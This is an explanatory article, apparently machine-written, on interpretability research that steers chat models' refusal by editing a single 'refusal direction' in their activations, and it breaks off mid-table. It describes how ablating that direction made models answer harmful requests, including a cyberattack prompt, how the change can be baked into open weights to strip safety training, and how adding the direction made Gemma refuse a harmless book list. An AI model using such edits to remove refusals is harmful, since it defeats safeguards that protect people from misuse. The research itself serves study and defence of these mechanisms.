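# Affine Concept Editing and the Single Refusal Direction in Language Models

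## The 2024 finding that one direction controls refusal

Affine concept editing (ACE) changes a language model's behavior by editing the numbers inside it while it runs. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) proposed it in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* as a correction to an earlier finding about refusal, which is when a chat model declines a harmful request. The three worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab.

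Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models, meaning models whose internals anyone can download and inspect. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they reported that refusal in each model depends on a single direction in its internal activations. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased that direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

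### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most chat models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Anyone who has the model can pause the computation at some layer, change this vector, and let the computation continue. Changing a model's behaviour in this way is called steering.

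An activation has thousands of numbers that could be changed, so steering a model requires some idea of what each change will do. Most steering work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the further an activation extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

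*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains why training would produce a single direction for a concept. To predict the next word well, a model has to connect many different descriptions of the same thing, and it can do so efficiently by feeding them all into a single internal representation, called a feature. The paper's main example is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This intervention was needed to show that the feature affects what the model does, because a direction can correlate with a concept without playing any part in the model's behavior.

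The linear representation hypothesis is still unproven. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it among the core hypotheses in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. The work on refusal needs only a modest claim from this family, that a direction controls refusal and a simple method can find it.

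The simple method is to subtract one average from another. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts, which it refuses, and average the activations at some chosen layer and token. This is the harmful mean, r⁺. Do the same with harmless prompts, which the model answers, to get the harmless mean, r⁻. The difference in means is

r = r⁺ − r⁻

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one prompt, such as its topic and wording, and subtracting one average from the other removes what the two sets of prompts have in common. The resulting vector, r, represents the difference between the sets and serves as the refusal direction.

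To measure how much of r an activation v contains, one takes the projection of v on r, the part of v that lies along r:

proj(v) = (v · r / ‖r‖²) r

Here v · r is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖r‖ is the length of r. Two edits follow, and both were in use before 2024. The first is activation addition, which adds a multiple of r:

v′ = v + αr

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the direction. Marshall and colleagues call this contrastive activation addition (CAA), the name under which Nina Rimsky and colleagues described it in 2023. The second edit is directional ablation, which sets the projection to zero and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

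v′ = v − proj(v)

For example, suppose activations had only two entries, with a harmful mean of (4, 3) and a harmless mean of (0, 3). Then r is (4, 0). If a harmful prompt produces the activation (5, 2), its projection on r is (5, 0), so ablation turns it into (0, 2), while subtracting r once turns it into (1, 2). Adding or subtracting r moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes whatever component each one has along r.

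### Thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues first looked for a "refusal circuit", the particular components that together produce a refusal, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), their April forum post previewing the paper. They found rough outlines of one but learned little from it. So they considered a higher-level explanation, guessing that many different harmful prompts all lead to one intermediate feature, something like "should refuse", which then produces the refusal. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should cause refusal even when none is called for.

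The paper tests both predictions on chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed differences in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts. They did this at every layer and at several token positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, which gave many candidate vectors per model. They then compared the candidates on another 32 validation prompts of each kind and kept the one that best suppressed refusal without otherwise disturbing the model much.

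Ablation removed the direction at every layer and token, so the model could never represent it. Addition also acted at every token, but only at the layer the chosen vector came from, with α set to 1. Since r⁻ + r = r⁺, adding r once moves the average harmless activation to the harmful mean.

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten categories of misuse, and gave each reply two scores. The refusal score checks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a classifier made by Meta that labels a reply as safe or unsafe. Either score alone would mislead. When a forum reader asked about coherence, Arditi pointed out that if the edit had left a model repeating one word, its replies would count as compliant because they contained no refusal phrase, but Llama Guard 2 would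 label them safe. A real loss of refusal has to show up in both scores. Under ablation, refusals fell sharply and unsafe replies became common in models of every family and size tested.

Adding the direction had the opposite effect, making models refuse harmless instructions they normally answered. The test used 100 instructions from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. In the April post, which set the level along the direction instead of adding to it, Gemma 7B refused a request for five books on machine learning on the ground that such a list would be unethical.

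Calling the direction "necessary and sufficient" for refusal refers to these two results. It is necessary in the sense that nothing else in the activation reliably produced refusals once the direction was removed. "Sufficient" means that adding the direction was enough to cause a refusal, even when nothing in the prompt warranted one. Both terms describe rates measured under intervention on a few hundred prompts, and neither is meant in the strict logical sense.

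In earlier work on Llama 2 7B, the same group had found components that were sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary for it. These were a handful of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose outputs could make the model refuse a harmless prompt. But Arditi reported that when the group disabled those heads on a harmful prompt, the model still refused strongly. Other pathways could trigger refusal without them. Removing the single direction did stop refusal, which is some evidence that the direction lies downstream of several routes to refusal.

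The researchers chose directions by their effects on validation prompts and reported results on separate test prompts, which partly addresses the concern that the reported effects came from the selection process. In the April version, they chose directions only by how well they suppressed refusal, so they had not selected for the directions' ability to induce it. These results do not show that a model has only one such direction, and later researchers found several.

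It is much less clear what the direction represents than what it does. The models tended to refuse every harmful prompt in the training set and answer every harmless one, so a difference in means can't separate "this request is harmful" from "I should refuse". Some evidence suggested that models represent the two separately. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found directions in the model Vicuna 13B that distinguished harmful from harmless instructions about 90% of the time, even when extra text in the prompt had stopped the model from refusing. Arditi also mentioned preliminary signs that a model has a harmfulness feature before any safety training, and that the later training connects this feature to refusal. The paper leaves the question open. "Refusal direction" is a convenient label, and the vector may encode harm, danger, or something without a simple name.

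Arditi and colleagues also called their work an existence proof that such a direction exists in the models they tested. They said their method of extracting it relies on rules of thumb that others could probably improve, and they did not claim that the finding would hold for untested models, particularly larger or proprietary ones. Their caution still applies to steering in general, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as fragile, with effects that depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model's architecture. The 2024 experiments were mostly in English, but *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that the direction carries over across 14 languages.

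### Why ablation worked better than subtraction

Little of the method was new. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, recalled in a later review attached to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that the idea that most concepts are single directions had seemed standard wisdom at the time, and that the paper had not looked like a big deal. It has since passed 400 citations, and *Physics Steering* (2025) has applied the approach to a model of physical systems. Zou and colleagues had already induced refusal by addition, raising Vicuna 13B's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points.

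Switching refusal off was harder. Rimsky and colleagues had steered Llama 2 against refusal and changed its answers to multiple-choice questions, but they had little success when the model wrote freely. Arditi also reported that subtracting the direction at particular layers did not reliably stop refusals while keeping the text coherent. The 2024 work contributed an edit that consistently removed refusal and left the model otherwise functional.

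In Llama 3 70B, removing the refusal direction left the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, at 79.8, compared with 79.9 for the original model. The score on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular falsehoods, fell from 61.8 to 59.5, and Arditi and colleagues saw a drop on this test in the other models as well. They attributed it to the questions, some of which deal with conspiracy theories and stereotypes and so come close to what a chat model would normally decline to discuss. That seems plausible, though it also means that the edit affects how a model handles sensitive subjects as well as whether it refuses. They also noted that one can make the change permanent in a model's weights, which they took as a sign of how easily safety training can be removed from an open model.

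An appendix to the paper compares ablation with subtracting r. Subtraction could also suppress refusal, but it disturbed the models more, raising their prediction error on harmless text. The toy case above shows why. Subtracting r has roughly the right effect on a harmful prompt, because it moves the activation back towards the harmless ones. But a harmless activation such as (0.2, 3) already has almost no component along r. Ablation barely changes it, moving it to (0, 3), while subtraction moves it to (−3.8, 3), a region where the model's activations rarely or never fall in normal use.

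This explanation works only if harmless activations sit near zero along the direction. Arditi said they do when a reader of the April post asked whether simply adding the direction would have induced refusal less well. Arditi replied that it made little difference, because the projection on the refusal direction is approximately zero for most harmless prompts and strongly positive for harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues thought this was one reason ablation worked so much better than subtraction, and it had led them to try ablation.

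Arditi's rough intuition was that some features seem continuous, such as sentiment, which runs from very bad to very good and can be steered either way. Refusal looked more like an on-off switch, so it made more sense to remove the signal than to push it below zero.

If this picture is right, a projection of zero on r means refusal is off, and ablation sets every activation's projection to zero. But Arditi's reply gave no measurements, and the definition of r doesn't guarantee that zero means off. Because r is the difference between the harmful and harmless means, adding the same vector to both means leaves r unchanged but can give a harmless activation any projection on r.

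## Why the zero vector is the wrong starting point

Editing refusal requires choosing a direction to edit along and a point along it to treat as zero. Most theory available by early 2024 concerned the choice of direction.

### Theory before November 2024

Nora Belrose, who later co-developed ACE, argued for the difference in means in a 2023 post on the EleutherAI blog, *Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal*. Researchers never see the concept a model uses. They have labeled prompts, and the labels may be noisy or capture a slightly different concept. For refusal, the labels are "harmful" and "harmless", while the model may be tracking harm, danger, or whether to refuse.

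Belrose assumed that the model reads its concept from an activation v with a linear formula, β · v plus a constant, where β is an unknown vector. The only other assumption is that this readout predicts the researchers' labels better than a constant guess. Belrose proved that β must then have a positive dot product with r, and that any such β can meet the condition after rescaling. The labels therefore only restrict β to one half of the space. Moving an activation along r raises the readout for every β in that half. For any other direction, there is some β in that half for which the edit lowers the readout.

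Suppose r points along (1, 0) but someone edits along (0.8, 0.6), perhaps because that direction came from a trained classifier. The vector β = (1, −2) is still possible, since its dot product with (1, 0) is 1. But its dot product with (0.8, 0.6) is −0.4, so an edit intended to strengthen the model's concept would weaken it. The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. It also covers only edits that add a vector, and these change a linear readout by the same amount wherever the activation starts, so the theorem can't tell us where zero should be.

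Researchers also knew that activations aren't centred on the zero vector. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) wrote each activation as the sum of a multiple of the behaviour's vector, noise, and a constant offset b shared by all of a model's activations. The offset can obscure the concept. When they averaged GPT-2 XL's activations on fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, all three averages pointed to the same words, such as "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the average activation on general training text, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and "mystical", and the science-fiction vector to "interstellar". The same subtraction also improved vectors that make a model perform a simple task, such as naming a country's capital. At one layer of GPT-J-6B, it raised average accuracy on six such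 tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%.

The offset b cancels in a difference in means, but not in a single activation v. When v is projected onto r, the offset adds b · r/‖r‖² to the apparent amount of r in the activation, regardless of the prompt. Dang and Ngo (2026) found in *Centered Ablation* that activations at the last layer of chat models cluster far from the zero vector, so even harmless text can have a sizeable projection when measured from zero.

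Work on erasing concepts had its own way of handling the offset. Belrose and colleagues' *LEACE* (2023) asks how to stop every linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the classes have the same mean. For an edit of the form Pv + c, where P is a matrix and c a constant vector, this condition restricts only P. The constant moves all the class means by the same amount, so it can't bring them together or pull them apart. It does affect how large the edit is, and the smallest edit leaves the overall mean μ where it was:

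v′ = v − M(v − μ)

Here the matrix M picks out whatever in the activation correlates with the concept. With two classes, the edit moves every activation along the difference in means, by a distance that accounts for correlations with other directions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main eraser, also centers the formula on the mean.

The theorem also applies to directional ablation, where the constant is zero. Ablation makes the two sample means equal, so no linear classifier can separate the sample classes. But adding any constant shift after ablation would erase just as much. If ablation damages a model's output and another constant would not, the cause must be where the activations end up, which the theory of erasure doesn't cover.

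Erasing a concept is also different from steering it. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a model unable to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might well produce more toxic text. They looked for the smallest affine edit (a matrix plus a constant vector) that moves one class to the other's mean and leaves the other class alone. That edit adds the difference between the two means. For refusal, this would mean subtracting r from the activations of harmful prompts and leaving the rest unchanged. Their result gave a justification for the steering vectors that others were already using, and they credited Belrose with a similar result from about the same time.

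In a follow-up post, EleutherAI derives a symmetrical edit for erasure. If half the prompts are harmful, the edit adds r/2 to each harmless activation and subtracts r/2 from each harmful one, which centres both classes on the overall mean. Like Singh and colleagues' edit, it requires knowing each prompt's class. EleutherAI warns that because the shift depends on the class label, the label can leak back into the edited data. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often detected the concept better than those trained on the original data.

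### The assumption in the linear picture

Projecting an activation on r requires no label, and Marshall and colleagues took this route in November 2024. They began with the usual linear decomposition, which splits an activation into a part perpendicular to r and a part along it:

v = perp(v) + αr, where α = (r · v)/‖r‖²

and perp(v) is short for v − proj(v). If r stands for refusal, α measures how much refusal v contains. An edit can shift α by a fixed amount, which is activation addition. It can set α to zero, which is directional ablation. Or it can set α to some other chosen value.

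The zero vector has no component along the refusal direction, so the linear picture treats it as a default state without refusal. Marshall and colleagues objected that nothing justifies this. Typical activations are often far from the zero vector, and most behaviours in a network are typically present to some degree.

They proposed measuring from a reference point v₀ instead, an activation that stands for some known level of the behaviour:

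v = v₀ + perp(v − v₀) + αr, where α = r · (v − v₀)/‖r‖²

Now α is an affine function of v, meaning a linear function plus a constant, which here is −(r · v₀)/‖r‖². Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is also affine, since 0 °C becomes 32 °F. A projection of zero on r needn't mean there is no refusal, just as a reading of zero on either temperature scale doesn't mean there is no heat.

The paper's title, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, refers to this measurement. LEACE and the edits by Singh and colleagues were already affine, but Marshall and colleagues use the word to describe the quantity that the edit changes rather than the edit itself.

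Ablation assumes that zero is the right reference, which may be true for a given model but has to be checked. Only the part of v₀ along r affects α, so the check requires one number, the harmless mean's projection on r.

### Deriving affine concept editing

To set refusal to a level α, remove the activation's own projection on r, put the reference point's projection in its place, and add αr:

v′ = v − proj(v) + α₀r + αr

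Here α₀r is the projection of v₀. The direction of r is set by r⁺ − r⁻, but its length and the value of α₀ are not yet fixed. Marshall and colleagues fixed both by requiring the edited activations to average to the harmless mean r⁻ when α = 0 and to the harmful mean r⁺ when α = 1.

Now project both requirements on r. The term v − proj(v) has no component along r, so it drops out, leaving

α₀r = proj(r⁻)

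α₀r + r = proj(r⁺)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives r = proj(r⁺ − r⁻). Since r⁺ − r⁻ already lies along r, projecting it changes nothing, and r = r⁺ − r⁻. The ordinary difference in means has the right length as well as the right direction. Substituting proj(r⁻) for α₀r gives the definition of ACE:

v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + αr

This derivation uses only the components along r, but the two requirements concern the full averages. For the sample prompts, the full averages also match. If a share p of the prompts in a mixture of the two sample sets is harmful, the mixture's average activation is r⁻ + pr, which differs from r⁻ only along r. ACE overwrites the component along r, so the edited average is r⁻ + αr for any p. This is the harmless mean at α = 0 and the harmful mean at α = 1.

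Other inputs have no such guarantee. French poetry, for instance, might have an average activation of r⁻ + pr + u, where u is perpendicular to r. ACE doesn't change u, so the edited average is r⁻ + u + αr. Keeping u is desirable, because it presumably holds much of what makes the text French poetry, but the result is no longer an average that anyone has measured. The same caveat applies to most tokens in an ordinary prompt, because Marshall and colleagues computed their means at the last token of each prompt but applied the edit at every token.

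The match also holds only on average. Harmless activations vary along r, but ACE gives them all the same projection. Singh and colleagues derived a second edit that matches the target class's spread as well as its mean, though it too requires knowing which class an input belongs to.

### A worked example

Suppose again that activations have two entries, with a harmless mean of (3, 1) and a harmful mean of (7, 1), so r = (4, 0). The refusal levels of the harmless and harmful means are 0.75 and 1.75 when measured from the zero vector, and 0 and 1 when measured from the harmless mean.

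The table shows how each edit affects two activations, one from a harmful prompt and one from a harmless prompt. Levels are relative to the harmless mean.

| Edit | Harmful prompt | Level | Harmless prompt | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7.5, 1.2) | 1.125 | (2.5, 0.8) | −0.125 |
| Subtract r | (3.5, 1.2) | 0.125 | (−1.5, 0.8) | −1.125 |
| Add r | (11.5, 1.2) | 2.125 | (6.5, 0.8) | 0.875 |
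| Ablation | (0, 1.2) | −0.75 | (0, 0.8) | −0.75 |
| Ablation, then add r | (4, 1.2) | 0.25 | (4, 0.8) | 0.25 |
| ACE at α = 0 | (3, 1.2) | 0 | (3, 0.8) | 0 |
| ACE at α = 1 | (7, 1.2) | 1 | (7, 0.8) | 1 |

The two means are 4 apart, and ablation overshoots the harmless mean by 3. It also lowers the harmless activation from 2.5 to 0, although that activation had no refusal to remove. ACE at 0 barely changes the harmless activation.

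Ablation is a special case of ACE with α = −(r · r⁻)/‖r‖², which here is −12/16, or −0.75. This value depends on the model, so someone who ablates is choosing a level of refusal without knowing which one. When the harmless mean projects to zero on r, ablation is the same edit as ACE with α = 0.

This would explain why ablation worked so well on the first models, where Arditi believed harmless projections were close to zero. Ablation would cause problems in a model whose harmless mean is not close to zero along r. Marshall and colleagues found a possible example in a recurrent network of the RWKV family, which produced nonsense under ablation.

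In this example, LEACE would set the first entry of every activation to 5, halfway between the means, if harmful and harmless prompts were equally common and the two entries were uncorrelated. This suits erasure, because the midpoint is no closer to one class than to the other. It is less useful for steering, because the midpoint doesn't correspond to a behaviour anyone has asked for.

### What addition lacks

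The objection to the zero vector doesn't apply to activation addition, which needs no reference point. Adding αr raises an activation's component along r by α, whether that component is measured from the zero vector, the harmless mean or any other point, because changing the reference point shifts the values before and after the addition by the same amount.

The weakness of adding αr is that the result depends on where the activation started. In the table, adding r takes the harmless activation to 0.875 and the harmful one to 2.125. The gap between them is 1.25 both before and after the edit, and it would be the same for any α.

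Marshall and colleagues call a steering method standardized if its parameter determines how much of the behaviour appears, regardless of the prompt. They also require that a setting of 1 produce the behaviour and a setting of 0 prevent it. Addition can't meet this requirement because α = 0 makes no edit, so the model still refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. Ablation comes closer because it gives every activation the same projection, but it has only one setting.

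Addition can still force the same response to every prompt if α is large enough. Suppose the model refuses whenever an activation's level is above 0.5, halfway between the two means. Adding r then puts both activations in the table above the threshold, and subtracting r puts both below it. But some activations end up far beyond either mean, here at 2.125 or −1.125, as with subtraction in the 2024 experiments. ACE puts both activations on the same side of the threshold without going past the means.

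Marshall and colleagues noted that someone who only wants to bias a model towards refusing may prefer a method like addition to standardized steering, because addition keeps the model's own distinctions between prompts. ACE also fixes only the projection on r at the layer where it acts. The rest of the activation still carries information about the prompt, and if that information affects refusal in later layers, the model's behaviour will still vary between prompts at a fixed α.

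### The April 2024 formula

Part of ACE had already appeared in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 post. To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues measured the average projection of harmful activations on the refusal direction, and then set the projection of each harmless activation to that average. In the notation used here, the edit is

v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁺)

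because the average of the projections is the projection of the average. And since r⁺ = r⁻ + r, the last term equals proj(r⁻) + r, which makes this ACE at α = 1. Like ACE, the edit acted at a single layer and at every token.

The same post switched refusal off by setting the projection to zero, but used a measured level to switch it on. By June, the paper had replaced the measured level with plain addition, which preserves the differences between individual activations.

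Marshall and colleagues describe the precedent differently. They credit Arditi and colleagues with ablating the direction and then adding r back:

v′ = v − proj(v) + r

This edit measures from the zero vector and matches neither the April formula nor the June one. In the example, it moves both activations to 4 on the first entry, only a quarter of the way from the harmless mean to the harmful one, while the April formula moves them to 7. This edit and the April formula agree only if the harmless mean has no projection on r. Marshall and colleagues criticise such edits because their zero setting represents an unpredictable level of behaviour. That criticism is fair to ablation, but the April post had already avoided the problem for inducing refusal. ACE also used the harmless mean instead of zero for switching refusal off, and put refusal on and refusal off on a single scale.

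## What the tests on ten models showed

Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on ten open-weight chat models. They claimed that a given α produced more consistent behaviour across prompts under ACE than under activation addition, and that ACE worked on a model that produced nonsense under ablation. The evidence for these two claims comes from different experiments and differs in strength.

### How the experiments worked

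The models include Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and members of the Qwen, Yi and Gemma families, all of which are transformers. Marshall and colleagues also tested a recurrent network.

For each model, the researchers applied ACE to the residual stream at every token, in one layer near the middle of the network. They chose the exact layer by looking at how well steering worked. This was looser than the method of Arditi and colleagues, who ranked candidates by their scores on validation prompts. The choice could favour ACE if it was based mostly on ACE's results, and the researchers don't report whether they chose a separate layer for addition.

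They then ran harmful and harmless prompts at a range of α values and had Llama 3 70B Instruct judge the replies. Before each question, which asked whether the AI was refusing to answer or cooperate, the judge saw five worked examples. Two were refusals, one of a harmful request and one of a request for help with an email. A third showed a model agreeing to a harmful request. The other two were borderline replies that gave the user little but were labelled as non-refusals. In one, a chatbot explained that it had no favourite food because it couldn't eat. In the other, it told a user who asked about holiday destinations that the answer depended on their preferences.

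A judge like this should recognise refusals in unusual wording, which a search for stock phrases would miss. But it lacks the separate safety score that Arditi and colleagues used to catch incoherent replies. None of the judge's five examples contains incoherent text, and a judge that answered the question literally would classify such text as not a refusal. A broken model could therefore look fully compliant on a plot of refusals.

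### Reading the curves

The main results are plots of the probability of refusal against α, each with one line for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts. If steering were perfectly standardized, only α would matter, so the two lines would coincide. The vertical gap between them at any α shows how much the kind of prompt still affects refusal.

The two lines must coincide and also rise from near zero at α = 0 to near one at α = 1. If both stayed flat at the bottom of the plot, they would still coincide, but the method could not induce refusal.

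### Llama 3 8B

Marshall and colleagues printed Llama 3 8B's replies to two prompts, one asking what to keep in mind when changing careers and the other asking for help with a cyberattack.

| Edit | Career advice | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 0 | Answers | Refuses |
| Addition, α = 1 | Refuses | Refuses |
| ACE, α = 0 | Answers | Answers |
| ACE, α = 1 | Refuses | Refuses |

The methods differ only on the cyberattack prompt at α = 0, where addition makes no edit. These replies illustrate what standardized steering means but barely test it. A fair comparison would use a negative α with addition to turn refusal off.

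The curves are better evidence, since they cover a range of settings for both methods. According to Marshall and colleagues, ACE was clearly more standardized. It was still imperfect, because the lines for harmful and harmless prompts came close together only when α was slightly below 0 or slightly above 1. The researchers describe ACE at layer 15 of this model as nearly perfectly standardized at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5.

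Those settings lie outside the two means. In the worked example, with the harmless mean at 3 along r and the harmful mean at 7, they would put activations at 1 and 9. So the derivation gave roughly the right region but not the best settings. Moving a harmful prompt's activation to the harmless mean's level was apparently not quite enough to make the model respond as it would to a harmless prompt.

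This weakens the case against ablation a little. If the zero vector were at a level of about −0.5 in a model that behaved like Llama 3 8B, ablation would be close to the best setting for switching refusal off. Going past the harmless mean is therefore not a problem in itself, and may even help, but going much too far would be.

An intermediate α mostly changes how often the model refuses, because a single reply usually either refuses or doesn't. If the two lines are apart at that α, the rate still depends on whether the prompts are harmful, which limits the fine-grained control over refusals that Marshall and colleagues say ACE allows. For Llama 3 8B, the evidence for standardized control is strongest at the two ends of the α range, where ACE turns refusal on or off.

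### The other models

The appendix to an earlier version of Marshall and colleagues' paper has eighteen more plots, which would fit two for each of the nine remaining models. The researchers report that ACE improved on addition in these models too, including some in which every steering method struggled to control refusal fully. They don't discuss the difficult models individually or give a table of scores.

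The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report the average vertical distance between the two lines for each model and method. Those averages would have shown where ACE helped most and whether any of the gains were small enough to be noise. The results do support an effect in a consistent direction across several model families.

Marshall and colleagues also didn't test general ability, as Arditi and colleagues did before and after ablation. Without those test scores for ACE, we can't tell whether it disturbs an ordinary transformer less than ablation does. The evidence that it can disturb a model less comes from the recurrent network.

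### A recurrent network that broke under ablation

A transformer attends to all the earlier tokens when it processes a new one, so its total computation grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent neural network (RNN) instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the text, called its state, and updates it at every token. Its memory use stays constant, and its total computation grows in proportion to the length. RWKV is a family of recent RNNs that perform about as well as transformers of the same size. Their layers read from and add to a residual stream, as transformer layers do, so the steering formulas need no changes.

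Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, the model that Marshall and colleagues tested, came from earlier work at EleutherAI. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) asked whether methods developed on transformers would work on RNNs. They further trained a 7-billion-parameter version of RWKV on OpenHermes 2.5, a chat dataset from Nous Research according to EleutherAI's model card, *Hermes RWKV v5 7B HF*. They did the same with Mamba, a smaller RNN, and compared both with transformers of similar size.

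The steering tests used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal. Each question had two options, and the researchers measured how much adding a steering vector changed the probability that the model would choose the option showing the behaviour. Steering had the most effect in the middle layers. For refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), steering changed the RWKV model's probabilities less than Llama 2's. But positive and negative multiples of the vector had consistent effects across the RWKV model's layers, while Llama 2's responses were larger and more erratic, and stronger steering didn't always produce more of the behaviour.

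Paulo and colleagues also tried adding a vector to the RNN's state. This worked, and a single addition just before the reply could switch a story about dogs from English to French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. They thought this might be because changes to the residual stream already feed into the state.

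These experiments would not have revealed a problem with the zero vector, because they all used addition, which needs no reference point. The one hint was that the typical length of activations differed so much between models that steering vectors of equal length had unequal effects. Paulo and colleagues noticed this and so decided not to rescale the vectors to a standard length.

When Marshall and colleagues used ablation on the RWKV model, it answered the cyberattack prompt with a string of digits, punctuation marks and fragments of words. With ACE at α = 0, it wrote a fluent reply that went along with the request. After inspecting the activations by hand, the researchers concluded that ablation was far too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2.

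This fits the theory well if the RWKV model's harmless mean lies far from zero along r, but the researchers give no measurements from their inspection. If they had reported the mean's position along r for each model, others could have predicted which models ablation breaks.

The printed replies all come from one prompt, and none is from the unedited model. They show that the model could still write after ACE, but not that ACE removed a refusal, because the unedited model might not have refused this prompt. The abstract refers to "models" that become incoherent under ablation, but the paper names only this one.

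### Whether the two edits used the same layers

Another difficulty with the RWKV comparison is that Marshall and colleagues don't specify the layers at which they ablated the direction. They describe the test as a replication of the earlier method, in which Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer, but they always applied ACE at a single layer.

If both edits acted at the same single layer, the edited activations differed only by a constant vector, the harmless mean's projection on r. Adding that vector back turned nonsense into fluent text, so in that case the position of the activations must have caused the nonsense. If ablation acted at every layer, some of the damage could also have come from making dozens of edits instead of one.

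The published code doesn't settle the matter. EleutherAI's *Steering Llama 3 (and Llama 2)* (2024) includes options for editing one layer or all of them, and for editing the prompt, the reply or both. Its instructions don't mention RWKV, and the last listed change is dated 2 August 2024, about three months before the paper appeared. The instructions also mention files that record runs with various combinations of settings, which suggests the researchers tried more variants than they reported.

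A misplaced zero point is the most likely cause of the incoherence. Editing every layer can't fully explain it, because Arditi and colleagues did that in thirteen transformers and the models kept working. Recurrence alone can't explain it either. An edit to an RNN's residual stream affects its state and can carry over to later tokens, but ACE also edited every token and the model stayed coherent. Two simple controls would make the case for a misplaced zero point much stronger: ablating at ACE's single layer, and applying ACE at every layer with each layer's own harmless mean.

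### Why control was incomplete

Marshall and colleagues offer two possible reasons why ACE's control was imperfect. The steering vectors might be flawed, or ablation might not fully erase the information about refusal.

Suppose first that the vector r is flawed, and later layers read refusal along a somewhat different direction β. ACE gives every activation the same projection on r, but the projection on β still varies between prompts because β has a component perpendicular to r. Two prompts at the same α can then fall on different sides of the model's threshold for refusing. A more extreme α moves activations further from the threshold, so the remaining variation matters less. That would explain why α values of −0.5 and 1.5 worked better than 0 and 1.

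If erasure is incomplete, any information that survives at that layer and token position must be nonlinear, because ablation already stops every linear classifier from working on the sample prompts. Information could also survive at other token positions, where the same edit may not make the means equal, and reach the reply through later layers. Here too, a more extreme α could help by outweighing what is left.

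Marshall and colleagues tried replacing ablation with more sophisticated erasure methods, including LEACE. In preliminary experiments, these methods did not improve standardization and often made it worse. The paper gives no figures for these experiments.

LEACE offered little advantage as an eraser, since it too removes only linear information. When the component along r is correlated with other parts of the activation, LEACE also keeps the portion that those parts predict, which seems unhelpful for steering. Suppose the earlier example has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and the first entry tends to rise by 0.5 for each unit of the second. LEACE would move the activation (7, 3) to (6, 3) and (7, −1) to (4, −1), while ACE at α = 0 would give both a first entry of 3. LEACE changes the activations less but leaves them at different levels along r. Standardized steering is meant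 to remove that variation, so its presence may partly explain why LEACE did worse.

The LEACE result therefore doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct. An edit using a better estimate of the direction would test the first, and a nonlinear eraser would test the second. Marshall and colleagues left open for future work whether linear methods can fully erase a concept like refusal, and whether ACE works reliably on other behaviours.

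## What later work made of the correction, 2025 to 2026

ACE moves the zero point for refusal but still edits along a single direction. Later research is relevant to both choices, which are independent of each other. A model could have one refusal direction with its zero point away from the zero vector, or several refusal directions with their zero points at the zero vector.

### ACE against the linear edits

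In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared ACE with the edits of Arditi and colleagues on eight chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They left out the first Qwen generation, partly because earlier work on ACE had found pathological refusal behaviour in it. The comparison was not wholly independent, since Marshall and colleagues thank Vincent Siu for feedback on the original ACE paper.

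COSMIC chooses the direction automatically, using only activations. Marshall and colleagues had chosen theirs by inspecting results, and Arditi and colleagues had looked for refusal phrases in the output. COSMIC computes a difference in means at every layer for each of the last five token positions before the reply, then tries each one as an edit. Removing a good direction should make harmful prompts' activations resemble those of harmless prompts, and adding it should do the reverse. COSMIC measures the resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

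Siu and colleagues then tested both kinds of edit on 512 harmful and 512 harmless prompts. The table gives scores for six models, with directions selected by COSMIC.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered: ablation | ACE, α = 0 | Harmless prompts refused: addition | ACE, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 84% | 100% | 98% |
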